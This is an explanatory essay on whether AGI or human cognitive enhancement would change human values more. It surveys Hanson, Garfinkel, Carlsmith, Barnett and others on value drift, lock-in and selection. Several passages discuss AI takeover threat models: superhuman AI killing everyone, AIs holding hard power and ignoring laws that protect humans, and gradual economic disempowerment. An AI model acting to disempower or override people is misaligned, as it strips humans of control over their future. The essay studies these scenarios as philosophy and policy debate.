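# Whether AGI or human cognitive enhancement would change human values first, and which would change them more

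## What is being compared, and what counts as a change in values

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Human cognitive enhancement raises people's mental ability beyond the ordinary range by genetic, chemical, surgical or electronic means. Either one, taken far enough, could lead to superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. People who think about the long-term future disagree about which would change human values more, meaning what people and societies care about and use to judge outcomes.

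### The two technologies, and a case between them

Definitions of AGI differ enough that the same system can meet one and fail another. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures AI systems with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. The AI researcher François Chollet looks instead at how efficiently a system learns skills that are new to it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are already AGI against five families of definition, and found that it held only under the family that scores task performance.

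The evidence for that exercise dated from 2024 and 2025, and AI systems have improved since. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a test in Chollet's series in which the system must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. That month Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. By some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while other researchers whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) think that it has yet to arrive. For a question about values, whether a system is called AGI matters less than how many decisions people hand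 over to machines, and they can hand over many before anyone agrees that AGI exists.

Enhancement has the opposite problem, since almost anything qualifies. Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, define it as any amplification of the mind's core capacities through better information processing, inside the head or outside it. That includes schooling, coffee and the World Wide Web. It would also include working with a capable AI assistant, which would make AGI itself the largest enhancement and leave no clear distinction to compare. The narrower, biomedical definition keeps the two separate.

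Cognitive enhancement includes several methods. In embryo selection, parents who use in vitro fertilisation choose which embryo to implant by its predicted traits. The prediction comes from a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The score works only for traits with some heritability, which is the share of a trait's variation in a given population that goes with genetic differences. Gene editing changes DNA, so it can introduce variants that neither parent carries. Drugs such as modafinil and Ritalin, which some students take before exams, act on the brains of people who already exist. A brain-computer interface passes signals between a brain and a computer, and how much it enhances someone depends partly on the computer's software, which may well be an AI. All of these methods aim to improve ability and would change values, if at all, as a side effect.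 Moral enhancement aims to change values directly, by using biomedical means to make people more altruistic or fair.

Whole-brain emulation falls between AGI and enhancement. An emulation, or em, would be a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and behaves as the original would. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish an emulation, which would produce the brain's outputs by running the same internal dynamics, from a simulation, which only matches those outputs. The scholarly version of their work, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), gives the example of a simulation based only on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the simulation would probably invent something plausible, while an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

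The same gap matters for values. An em would start with its original's drives and attachments, whereas a chatbot imitating the same person might only sound as if it had them. But an em would be software, so whoever controlled it could copy it and perhaps edit it. Human emulation is a long way off. As of 2025, the largest piece of human brain that anyone had mapped down to its synapses was about a cubic millimetre.

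### Which comes first, which changes more, and who is to judge

Arguments about AGI and enhancement tend to mix three questions: which comes first, which changes values more, and whether the change is for the worse. One technology could come first while the other changes values more, and neither fact would settle whether the change is for the worse.

Which technology comes first depends on how advanced each must be to count. Coffee is an enhancer in Bostrom and Roache's sense, and people have drunk it for centuries, so the useful comparison is between the arrival of AGI and the arrival of enhancement strong enough to matter. The order is also important because whichever technology arrives first will shape the other. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, assumes that AGI would speed up invention so much that civilisation would go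 through many later technologies within years or decades. On that assumption, strong enhancement would soon follow AGI, and it would be hard to say which of them had changed people's values. If strong enhancement came first, enhanced people would build AGI and choose its goals.

There is no agreed way to measure the size of a change in values. One could measure how far an individual's priorities move, how many agents hold the new priorities, how much power those agents have, or how long the change lasts. A drug that made one person in a million indifferent to their own children would drastically change those people's values but hardly affect human values overall.

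Whether a change in values is for the worse depends on who judges. Almost any change looks like a loss by the standards an agent holds now. Suppose an agent ranks outcomes by a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number, and its later self acts on a different function, U′. If both have the same options and knowledge, the act that scores highest on U′ can't score higher on U than the act that scores highest on U, so the change is at best harmless by the agent's current values. The AI-safety researcher Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, notes that expected utility theory for this reason treats every change of values as undesirable or irrational. The later self, judging by U′, will be glad of the change. Enhancement complicates the argument, because an enhanced self does not have the same options and knowledge. Someone whose values changed a little but who became far more capable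 might serve their old values better than their old self could.

### Two routes by which values change

A civilisation's values can change because existing people come to want different things, or because new agents with different values take over the decisions. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, starts from an older account by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher that allows for both, since people can acquire or abandon values and the distribution of a value across society can shift. Replacement already happens as each generation dies and its children think somewhat differently. AI could make it much faster and more thorough.

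In a hypothetical economy, people direct all the spending, 100 units a year. AI systems then take over most of the work and most of the investment decisions. Thirty years later, people spend 200 units a year and AI systems direct another 1,800, most of it on computing hardware and on calculations that no person asked for or could follow. People still want the same things, including food, company and respect, and they can afford more of what money buys. But their share of the economy's spending has fallen from 100% to 10%.

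The figures are imaginary, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern and calls it relative disempowerment. It argues that economies have served human wants largely because they needed human workers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If machines did the work, most people would lose their wages and much of their influence as customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to change along with the economy, so both routes would probably operate at once.

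The people in the example have lost most of their say over the future without changing their minds about anything. This is not a change in human values if the subject is psychology, but it is a relevant change if the subject is what shapes the future. Much of the disagreement about AGI and enhancement comes from people having different subjects in mind.

Cognitive enhancement and AI could each change a society's values in more than one way, and those ways overlap. Drugs and implants alter people who already exist. Embryo selection instead changes which people are born, so it would affect a society's values as each generation replaces the last. AI systems can take over decisions, but they can also influence existing people by persuading them or keeping them company.

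### Drives, personal values and social norms

The claim that human nature is stable can be true of one level of motivation and false of another. Motivation can be roughly divided into three levels. Drives are inherited sources of motivation, such as hunger, fear, attachment and the wish for status. Personal values are what someone cares about and judges by, such as honesty, a religion or the welfare of animals. Social norms are the rules a group expects its members to follow, whatever they privately think. The levels overlap, but distinguishing them prevents many misunderstandings.

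Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, drew a similar contrast in a talk, according to the notes in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*. People still get hungry and sleepy and need shelter, so in that sense human values have not changed, but laws and mission statements have changed a great deal. Ammann describes how new methods of contraception raised questions about sex, marriage and women's rights, and changed people's attitudes to all of them. The sex drive itself presumably did not change. Stable drives also don't guarantee stable behavior, because the same wish for status can lead one man to fight duels and another to publish papers.

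The technologies differ in how deeply they can change people. Schooling, propaganda and chatbots work mostly on personal values and norms. Drugs, implants and genetic changes could in principle change inherited drives too. An AI system has no inherited drives, and whatever plays their part comes from its design and training. This creates the problem of alignment, which is how to make what an agent pursues match what its makers, or humanity, want it to pursue.

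### Malleable values and legitimate change

Ammann's premise is that human values are malleable, meaning that they can change over a person's life and typically do. A person may replace an old value with a new one, as when a meat-eater comes to think that animals matter morally and turns vegetarian. They may add a value, coming to prize compassion as well as courage. Or they may refine a value they already hold, as when someone who took honesty to mean not saying false things comes to think it also rules out other ways of deceiving.

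For Ammann, such a case is real change only if the person could have ended up with different values. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, but could about as easily come to defend a strong state, on the ground that a monopoly of force keeps violence down. If the child were bound to become a pacifist, growing up would only develop a value that was there from the start. Her main argument is that the mind is limited, so nobody begins life with a picture of everything they will have to judge. People therefore run into situations on which they have no view, and forming one adds something to their values.

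Ammann rejects the usual objection that only shallow values change, because one can postulate a deeper, fixed value behind any change. When a man learns to love poetry, for example, perhaps he has only found a new way to get pleasure, which he wanted all along. But this explanation would fit any new taste, so it cannot predict whether he will come to like jazz. Her argument works well against the claim that fundamental values never change, but not against the milder claim that some values are much harder to change than others. Ammann accepts the milder claim and gives the wish not to be hungry as an example of a hardwired value. That claim is enough to argue that biology holds human motivation in place.

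If values change all the time, change itself cannot be the problem. Ammann's workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate change by how the change came about, regardless of whether the new values are better. Three people might come to love jazz in different ways. One suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening, free to stop whenever he likes. Another joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. The third watches whatever a recommendation algorithm selects. The first change is legitimate, the second is illegitimate, and the third is mixed. Legitimacy depends on how far the person determined the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

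AI can fail this test by causing illegitimate changes in values or by preventing legitimate ones. The test fits some kinds of enhancement less well. An adult can usually stop taking a drug. A person who grew from a selected embryo had no say in the selection, although no child has ever had a say in its genes.

### Value drift and value lock-in

Value drift is gradual change in values that earlier holders did not choose and might not endorse. It happens across generations and within single lifetimes, even when no one acts maliciously. Children come to hold different values from their parents, circumstances change, and after enough time the founders of an institution would not recognise what it stands for.

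Value lock-in is an event after which the values that steer a civilisation are very unlikely to leave a narrow range. Forethought adopts a two-part definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before the event, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. After it, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will adopt others. The definition covers only the powerful, so what everyone else wants could keep changing without ending the lock-in. It also allows a society's values to keep changing within the narrow range.

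Death has so far limited lock-in, because rulers cannot fix the values of their successors. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People who could edit their own preferences might also give themselves an unshakeable faith and the wish to keep it. A lock-in would preserve whatever drift had produced by then, although someone who fears one may welcome a little of the other.

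### Who holds which view

Hanson thinks that values would change about as much without AI, since culture already makes people capable of a very wide range of values and genetic engineering would widen it. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, replies that biology strongly biases humans towards certain values and that AI systems need not share this bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic and expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) paraphrases them as arguing that knowing how a mind was trained is little help in predicting what it will want in other circumstances, much as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream.

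Transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome biological limits, have long pointed out that changing those limits raises moral questions that people had not settled, so enhancement may change people's standards along with their abilities. MacAskill takes value lock-in seriously because he expects that technology after AGI will probably let people choose their own preferences precisely. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that lock-in will happen, because he thinks the only scenario that could come close to producing it is "foom", a sudden leap in which one AI outgrows all its rivals, and he has never found that likely.

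## The view that human values would change as much without AI

Robin Hanson's 2018 blog post *On Value Drift* argues that people who worry about changing values have no special reason to worry about AI. Hanson accepted that machines would probably outcompete humans for jobs, but he couldn't see how this made value drift much worse, because he expected the values of human descendants to drift a long way too. His argument depends largely on how strange a future without AI would be.

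### How far humans could drift by themselves

Hanson starts from the claim that culture can already make people want very different things. *Tales from the Drift Wars* (2023), by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases several conversations that Hanson recorded on the subject. In conversation with the AI researcher Katja Grace, Hanson lists gender, family, work and religion among the areas where values have changed, and he calls human plasticity the main lesson of anthropology. Values change through cultural evolution. Groups differ in their practices, the more successful groups grow and others copy them, and when the environment changes, different practices succeed. Foragers who became farmers took on values that suited farming. Wealth has since eased the pressures that held those values in place, and Hanson thinks people in rich societies have partly returned to forager values, accepting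 hierarchy and obedience at work but living more like foragers at home.

Hanson thinks genetic engineering and ems, which are computer emulations of human brains, would widen the range further. Ems would be as plastic as the brains they copied, and editing them directly might make them more so. Hanson concedes that other kinds of AI could in principle hold any values at all. But in the shorter run he expects them to work in or near roles that humans once filled, and companies to sell AIs that act as if they shared their customers' values. Children acquire values partly by acting as if they had them, under pressure from schools and parents, so he sees no reason why the same method should fail with AIs.

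Hanson also thinks human values change mostly as new people arrive, so new humans with new values seem to him as much of a problem as new AIs with new values. Past drift looks to him like a random walk, in which each step's direction is unrelated to the last, so he sees no obvious limit to how far values can drift.

In a random walk where each generation moves values one unit in a random direction, the typical distance from the starting point after n generations is √n units, which is 10 units after 100 generations and 100 units after 10,000. If something also pulls values back, so that each generation keeps only 90% of the distance it inherited before taking its own step, the typical distance levels off at about 2.3 units (the square root of 1/(1 − 0.9²)). After three generations the two processes are hard to tell apart, with typical distances of 1.7 and 1.6 units. A few generations of rapid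 change are therefore weak evidence that human values have no limits. In his reply about biology, Ben Garfinkel is in effect arguing that such a pull exists.

### AIs as descendants

In May 2023 Hanson posted *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, which asks readers to suppose that humanity somehow prevents, forever, any AIs that might take control. He meant this to separate what people dislike about AI from what they dislike about the distant future. In an April post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he had argued that anyone who thinks AIs will be far less aligned than human descendants must also think that human descendants are far less likely to kill earlier generations, even if culture starts to change much faster. He asked readers how sure they were of that. One replied that he and his friends welcome new technology in general, but fear superhuman AI because humans have wiped out many less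 intelligent species.

However, the future without AI is hard to specify. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, tells Hanson in one of the conversations that he can't easily picture technology advancing while computers never become intelligent. Preventing intelligent computers might take a totalitarian government, and its effects on people's values would be hard to separate from the effects of having no AI. Such a government might also stop much of the drift that Hanson's comparison relies on.

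In September 2025 Hanson used the same comparison against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect powerful AI to kill everyone because nobody can predict from its training what it will want. Hanson points out that their reasoning would apply equally to descendants who aren't machines. If all future creatures that change through training or selection are divided into a small "us" and a big "them", the same steps lead to the conclusion that they will kill us. Humanity would then have to prevent any large group of changed descendants from existing. Hanson concludes that the argument proves too much, and he doubts three of its premises. He thinks that joy is probably common among minds, that a mind's training gives some evidence of what it will want later, and that people may have a long period in which to react to AIs' behaviour and reward what they like.

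Readers of the review argued about how well anyone can predict what a mind will want. Falk Lieder thought a taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution equips limited minds with rough detectors for things that used to be useful, and new things can set them off. Erich Grunewald answered that nobody could have derived poetry, chess or monasticism that way. He meant these examples to support Yudkowsky and Soares, but they support Hanson about as well, since human culture produced all of them without AI.

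Hanson's *AI is Acceleration* (2026) extends the claim from values to jobs, art, consciousness and other matters. In each case, he thinks AI mostly brings forward a problem that would have come anyway. On values, he says that ancestors have made great sacrifices for their descendants, even though the descendants have always grown more capable than their living ancestors, eventually won most conflicts with them, and changed their norms when the ancestors disapproved. He expects AIs to behave as earlier descendants did by default, because they will descend from humans and inherit many human features. To stop them, humans would need powers over their descendants that no earlier generation has had.

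The historical record supports his claims about changing values better than his claims about conflict between generations. The disputes that older generations have lost to younger ones have mostly been about religion, marriage or who should govern, and the older side lost largely because its members died of old age. This is weak evidence about conflict with AI descendants that arrive within a few years, grow up outside any family and may not need the generation before them.

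### Do lasting values change, or only their expression?

Grace's main objection is that much of what Hanson calls a change in values is only a change in means. She suspects that a core, such as wanting to experience happiness, has stayed much the same. She would not mind coming to like different foods, for example, but she would mind losing the enjoyment of food. Hanson replies that the ancients cared much less about happiness than people do now, and that people are poor judges of which of their goals are fundamental. They can't tell whether they want profits in order to be liked or the reverse, so they have little basis for faulting an AI for pursuing profit for the wrong reasons.

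Grace accepts that she can't state her fundamental values exactly, but she is confident that a world where nothing happens except a number growing in a ledger would lack what she cares about, because no one would be there to experience it. Hanson suggests that companies could add experience cheaply, as a module, if customers wanted it. Grace doubts that conscious joy comes as a module, and thinks that people hiring a cook or a chauffeur might prefer one with no inner life.

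Hanson then describes how values can be stated more and more abstractly. Someone who loves a particular song might accept its disappearance as long as people still like hip hop. They might accept the end of hip hop if people still like music, and the end of music if people still enjoy something difficult that rewards skill. Hanson finds no principle for deciding where to stop. He adds that a person's choices reveal their preferences clearly only among options close to those they have faced, so past behaviour gives little guidance about the more abstract values.

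This weakens Grace's position somewhat. Anyone free to describe values as abstractly as they like can present every change as a new expression of an old value, which makes the claim that core values have lasted uninformative. But Hanson's position has a problem too. Not knowing which level of abstraction matters doesn't show that human values have changed at every level. Every known society has made music, while an economy of AIs might make none, a loss that no human culture has ever caused. Hanson expects AIs to keep human concerns, because people are making them in their own image. He thinks future AIs will continue human disputes, such as Plato against Aristotle, and feel strongly about them. He says ChatGPT already cares about *Star Trek* versus *Star Wars*, but Grace replies that it can only briefly pretend to.

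In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related objection: he thinks that an average ancient Greek, after the shock wore off, would approve of much of the modern world, including the end of slavery. Hanson replies that the Greek would deplore other changes: people no longer worship his gods, honour their lineage or respect their elders, and they put romance above duty to family. Mowshowitz regards many of these old practices as means to order and prosperity. He thinks people worshipped Apollo to get something in return, and would stop once they saw that it did no good. Hanson doesn't think that people experience their attitudes to marriage, war and death as means to anything. He also thinks that argument rarely changes values, and that people mostly go along with the world as it changes. The disagreement is hard to settle with evidence, because modern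 surveys of values cover only a few recent decades.

### From random drift to selection

Hanson has not always described drift as a random walk. His 2021 post *On Evolved Values* predicts that our descendants will mainly value reproduction, because values that promote it leave more copies of themselves. He sees only one way to avoid this: stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and he fears that such a civilisation would slowly rot.

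In his more recent work, he worries that selection has become too weak. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his argument that cultural evolution needs enough variety and selection among behaviours to keep up with changes in the environment and with the culture's own drift. If some groups have a harmful norm and others lack it, the harm is visible and the norm can die out. If nearly everyone adopts the same norm at once, there is nothing to compare it with. Hanson thinks that until a few centuries ago there were many cultures, which changed slowly and suffered severely when they made bad choices. Competition between firms still disciplines business and technology, but in love, parenting and government, variety and selection have fallen while change has sped up.

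Hanson distrusts the stories people tell about moral progress. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he describes changes in values as the outcomes of fights between factions, after which the winners explain why everyone should be pleased. In *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a sympathetic critic asks why the argument needs a theory of cultural evolution, when one could simply say that liberal societies have falling birth rates and that illiberal ones will replace them. Hanson replied that the worry is indeed about losing what people value in their culture when very different cultures replace it. A reader of *AI is Acceleration* questioned his use of "adaptive", arguing that if an adaptive culture is one that spreads, then premodern cultures weren't adaptive either, because modern culture replaced them.

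The newer theory makes it harder to claim that AI would change only the timing. A random walk has no set direction, whereas selection pushes values towards whatever spreads, and different things spread among humans and among machines. Humans raise their children for most of two decades, so selection has favoured people who become attached to children. An AI system can multiply as fast as someone will pay for hardware, and attachment to children doesn't help it. Hanson's own account of inheritance also supports this distinction. He told Mowshowitz that if selection were simple and strong enough to have a single answer, the starting point wouldn't matter. He thinks it does matter in the actual world, as it has for the locations of cities and the choice of computer languages, which persist long after the original reasons for them have gone. If so, a future that starts from AI could end up with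 values that a future of changed humans would not.

Hanson even thinks AI might rescue civilisation from cultural drift. He expects that selection among AIs or ems working for subsistence wages could make culture outside work adaptive again sooner than it otherwise would be, and he has grown a little more hopeful about drift if human-level AI or ems arrive before the present civilisation declines. It is less clear how much of what people now love about their culture would survive, since he also expects large capitalist organisations to constrain private life more than they do today.

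### Why aligning AI once would not be enough

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, reaches a similar conclusion in discussing AI alignment. He argues that even if engineers gave the first smarter-than-human AIs exactly the values they intended, this would not guarantee that later AIs share those values, because values drift almost anywhere that agents vary and some of them spread more than others. Preventing that, he says, would require solving value drift in general. He doesn't know what a good solution would be, and he suspects that some proposals, such as a permanent and very strict worldwide regime against cultural, biological and artificial evolution, might be worse than the drift.

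Small errors add up quickly when generations are short. If each generation passes on 99% of its values, about 37% remain after 100 generations. At 25 years each, 100 human generations take 2,500 years. If developers replaced their AI systems every six months and each replacement also lost 1%, the same loss would take 50 years. The loss need not be that large, because a computer can copy a file without error. But a developer who trains a new, more capable system does more than copy a file, and competition gives developers a reason to change the values they pass on.

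Barnett's critics answer that if AIs with the intended values hold nearly all the computing power and weapons, they can prevent drift by stepping in whenever humans or newer AIs stray too far. Barnett replies that variation and selection were changing the world's inhabitants long before humans existed, and that he expects this to continue unless a strong force opposes it. His critics think well-aligned AIs would be that force. If those AIs succeeded, the result would be close to value lock-in, which Hanson considers unlikely. Barnett has shown that drift could happen even if AIs are aligned at first, but he hasn't shown that it's inevitable.

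### Whose clock?

If AI mainly speeds up change, the speed itself might be harmful. Hanson partly agreed in 2018, writing that faster change makes drift worse for people with intermediate discount rates. A person's discount rate is how quickly their concern for events declines the further in the future those events are.

A simple model shows why he singled out intermediate rates. Suppose someone discounts the future at a rate δ per year, and the share of the world still run by their values shrinks at a rate d per year. The share of the total discounted future run by their values is then δ/(δ + d). The table compares a drift of 1% a year with one of 10%.

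| Discount rate per year | Share kept, slow drift | Share kept, fast drift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (very impatient) | 98% | 83% |
| 1% (intermediate) | 50% | 9% |
| 0.01% (very patient) | 1% | 0.1% |

The impatient person keeps most of what they care about whether values drift slowly or quickly. The patient person loses nearly all of it even with slow drift, and faster drift removes nine-tenths of what remains. The person in between loses the most percentage points when drift speeds up.

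Hanson adds that altruists should discount by the actual rate of change rather than by calendar time. If δ rises tenfold along with d, the fraction stays the same and the calculated harm disappears. In his 2025 review, he again says he isn't sure why he should care about clock time rather than the rate of events that "key creatures" experience.

One could measure that rate by doublings of the economy. According to Lantz, Hanson puts the doubling time at about 15 years now, 1,000 years a few centuries ago, and 250,000 years some 20,000 years ago. Ten doublings took 10,000 years at the pace of farming societies and take 150 years at today's pace. They would take ten years if the economy came to double every year. Hanson thinks people would still be adapting at that speed. Mowshowitz, who thinks people barely keep up with the present rate, asks whom Hanson means by "we", and Hanson answers that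 he means whoever the dominant actors in the economy are.

Hanson's claim would still be true if the dominant actors were AIs that could adapt comfortably while the humans around them failed to. Human lives don't speed up when the economy does. When values change over 150 years, the change comes mostly through people who grew up with it, but a change over ten years affects people who have already made plans and promises under the old values. Elections, court cases and childhoods don't speed up either, so fast change leaves fewer chances to notice a mistake and reverse it. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson advises that people should want insurance against suddenly losing their jobs during their working years, which makes sense only because a career lasts decades however fast the economy grows.

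Aaronson gives another reason to care about speed. He says people can accept a change of 1% per generation, even though it eventually adds up to a very different world, but an abrupt takeover leaves them much less opportunity to influence whatever replaces them. Counting doublings suits a historian comparing the start of a process with its end, but years also matter to people who live through it or hope to steer it.

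### Would drift without AI make drift with AI acceptable?

In *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024), a series of essays, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides Hanson's case into the claims that AIs will be more like us than people fear and that future humans will be less like us than people assume. He finds the first claim under-argued, because training an AI to fit into a human economy doesn't show that it has human-like values. Hanson also relies on law and social incentives to keep AIs from killing or overthrowing anyone. In the notes published by the Foresight Institute, he similarly holds that people keep the peace through laws and norms rather than by sharing values. Carlsmith doubts that laws protecting humans would still bind if AIs held most of the hard power. Hanson therefore passes over violent disempowerment, which is central to the fear he wants to explain away and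 is a different problem from descendants having alien tastes, even if both come from drift.

Carlsmith takes the second claim more seriously, although he suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by the present if they had time to reflect. If Hanson is right, human descendants would drift until their world was worthless by our standards. In AI safety jargon, they would be "paperclippers", after a hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith says that anyone who wants the future to have value would then need to exert more control over it, including over its humans, so Hanson's premise doesn't support a relaxed attitude.

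Hanson usually replies that we are glad the Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, since even creatures who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad of whatever process gave them their values. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad they hadn't fixed our values. If Aristotle would have come to see that slavery is wrong, the answer might be yes. But Hanson can't easily give that answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change in values.

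The next essay in the series raises the same challenge for those who fear AI. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, so a powerful agent whose goals are slightly wrong would produce a future worth almost nothing. Carlsmith asks why this argument wouldn't apply to most humans too. Two goals can agree in ordinary cases but diverge when pursued to the limit. For example, two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness might each fill the universe with something the other thinks is worthless. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that people should trust only themselves, and only as they are now. Carlsmith rejects that conclusion and thinks many humans would do far better with great power than an AI that only maximizes paperclips. If differences between humans turn out not to be so destructive, that is also some evidence about how much the differences between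 humans and AIs would matter.

Those who fear AI have to explain why changes in the values of human descendants trouble them less, and Hanson has to explain why we should accept changes that would horrify us. It isn't enough to say that these changes would happen anyway. One of Barnett's critics imagines a ten-year-old girl about to be hit by a car. A bystander tells her that her life isn't really at stake, because in 20 years she will have a different career and different values. She still has every reason to get out of the way, even though she will change.

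Hanson also objects to what preventing value change would require. He thinks only something like a world government could do it, and he fears that such a government would keep humanity in one solar system, slowly decaying. He would rather have descendants who spread through the galaxies, however weird they become. He also predicts that loyalty to one's lineage will outcompete loyalty to one's present form, though that gives nobody a reason to welcome the result. When Mowshowitz asks how bad things would have to get before he wished that nobody had built AI, Hanson says that he finds such judgments very hard. He says that vast uniformity would disappoint him, but he doesn't expect it.

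## The view that AGI matters more because biology holds human values in place

Two separate arguments support the view that AGI matters more for values than any change among humans. Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) argues that biology pushes humans towards certain values and need not push AI systems towards the same ones. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would let a civilisation keep to one set of goals for millions of years. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other, since the first implies that AGI lets values change in almost any direction and the second that it can stop them from changing.

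### Garfinkel's exchange about losing control

Garfinkel began by objecting that people who worry about AI often say humanity might lose control of its future, when humanity has never had much control of it. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming should replace foraging, or that states, slavery and stricter divisions between men and women should follow. He thinks no generation chooses the future as long as competition or random drift is strong.

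He suggested some clearer worries. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, future people might be unusually unhappy with their world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and settle certain things for good. All of this could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear weapons, failed because of politics, not because of how engineers had designed the bombs.

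A commenter asked whether Garfinkel thought that human values would drift arbitrarily far without new technology. The commenter doubted it, because humans of 150,000 years ago, humans now and the emulated people in Hanson's book *The Age of Em* did not seem very different on "some more absolute scale". AI, by contrast, the commenter said, could bring about futures that people today would endorse much less than whatever humans would otherwise choose. Garfinkel agreed on both points, but added that hunter-gatherers could have said the same about agriculture.

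The commenter then came across Hanson's 2018 post on value drift and said that Hanson agreed with Garfinkel, while Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with the commenter. Garfinkel replied that he didn't accept Hanson's main thesis. He thought human biology creates very strong biases towards certain values, if not hard constraints, and that AI systems would not need to share them. He therefore thought that anyone worried about future agents with very different and bad values should look first at AI.

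Christiano joined the discussion under Hanson's post, where one reader took him to be claiming that humans would converge on their true values if they had enough information and time to reflect. The reader objected that values depend on much besides information. Rich and poor people want different things, as do calm and angry people, and it is hard to say whose values are the true ones. If humans would converge, their values are drifting toward a particular set, and an AI that started with different values might never reach it. If the objection is right, no such set exists, but Garfinkel's argument is unaffected because it requires only that biology keep human values within some range.

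### Technology as the cause of past changes

Garfinkel thinks the arrival of AI could turn out much worse by today's standards than the arrival of farming was by foragers' standards. But he gives value drift a smaller role in history than Hanson does. In the move to farming, he thinks technology and the economy changed first, and much of the change in values followed. He doesn't think people took up farming because they had already become less egalitarian, fonder of slavery or more willing to risk disease.

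Another commenter offered a counterexample in which an accident of culture has lasted. For centuries vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in China, even in southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. The difference matters because factory farming may be one of the largest sources of suffering that humans cause. Garfinkel called it a good example and added that Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for more than a thousand years.

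He still thinks technology matters more over longer periods. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. The technology available at a given time favours some kinds of society, and after enough time only those kinds remain. He allows that random drift could matter more if selection became much weaker in the future, and Hanson now thinks this has happened.

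This history counts against Garfinkel's argument about biology. Forager societies, slaveholding empires and modern welfare states have all consisted of people with nearly the same genes, so biology allows the values of all three. Hanson can fairly reply that a bias that allows such different values isn't very strong.

The natural answer is to use the commenter's absolute scale, which compares human values with everything a mind could possibly want. Anthropologists compare humans with other humans, so the differences look enormous. On the absolute scale, all human societies might be close together, because they all have friendship, grief, music and quarrels about status. But nobody has a unit for measuring that distance, and it may not be what people care about. A Quaker would find a slave trader's values appalling even though the two would be close together on that scale.

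### Whether a strong bias is enough

The two scales require different claims about biology. Showing that humans could never end up with values as alien as an AI's would require hard limits on what humans can value. Some readers of Hanson's post thought such limits exist. One proposed that people everywhere prohibit murder and accept a duty not to let others starve. Another replied that humans escaped any such constraint long ago. The historical record supports the second reader, since governments have organised both massacres and famines, so these values are at most defaults.

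But Garfinkel's conclusion is only about where to look first, so a bias is enough to support it, as long as the bias constrains humans more than anything constrains AI systems. The effect of a bias also depends on the strength of the forces opposing it. The random-walk model from the discussion of Hanson's view already includes a pull towards the starting point. Selection adds a push of one unit per generation, always in the same direction. The table gives the distance at which each process levels off.

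| Share of distance kept each generation | Typical distance, random drift only | Average distance, steady push |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (strong pull) | 1.2 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 10 |
| 99% (weak pull) | 7.1 | 100 |
| 100% (no pull) | no limit | no limit |

If each generation keeps a share r of the distance values have already moved, random drift levels off at 1/√(1 − r²) times the size of one generation's change, and a steady push levels off at 1/(1 − r) times that size. A fairly weak pull is therefore enough to contain random drift, but it does much less against a steady push, where a hard limit would make a real difference. Garfinkel's argument therefore works better against Hanson's 2018 description of drift as a random walk than against his expectation that selection will favour whatever spreads.

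The model also shows what enhancement could do, because changing a strong pull to a weak one alters the result far more than another few centuries of drift would. Garfinkel compares AI systems with humans whose biology is intact, whereas Hanson includes genetic engineering among the things that will widen the range of human values. If people edited the genes behind attachment or fear, they would weaken the bias on which Garfinkel relies. His argument therefore favours AGI over ordinary cultural change, but favours it over enhancement only if enhancers leave those drives mostly alone.

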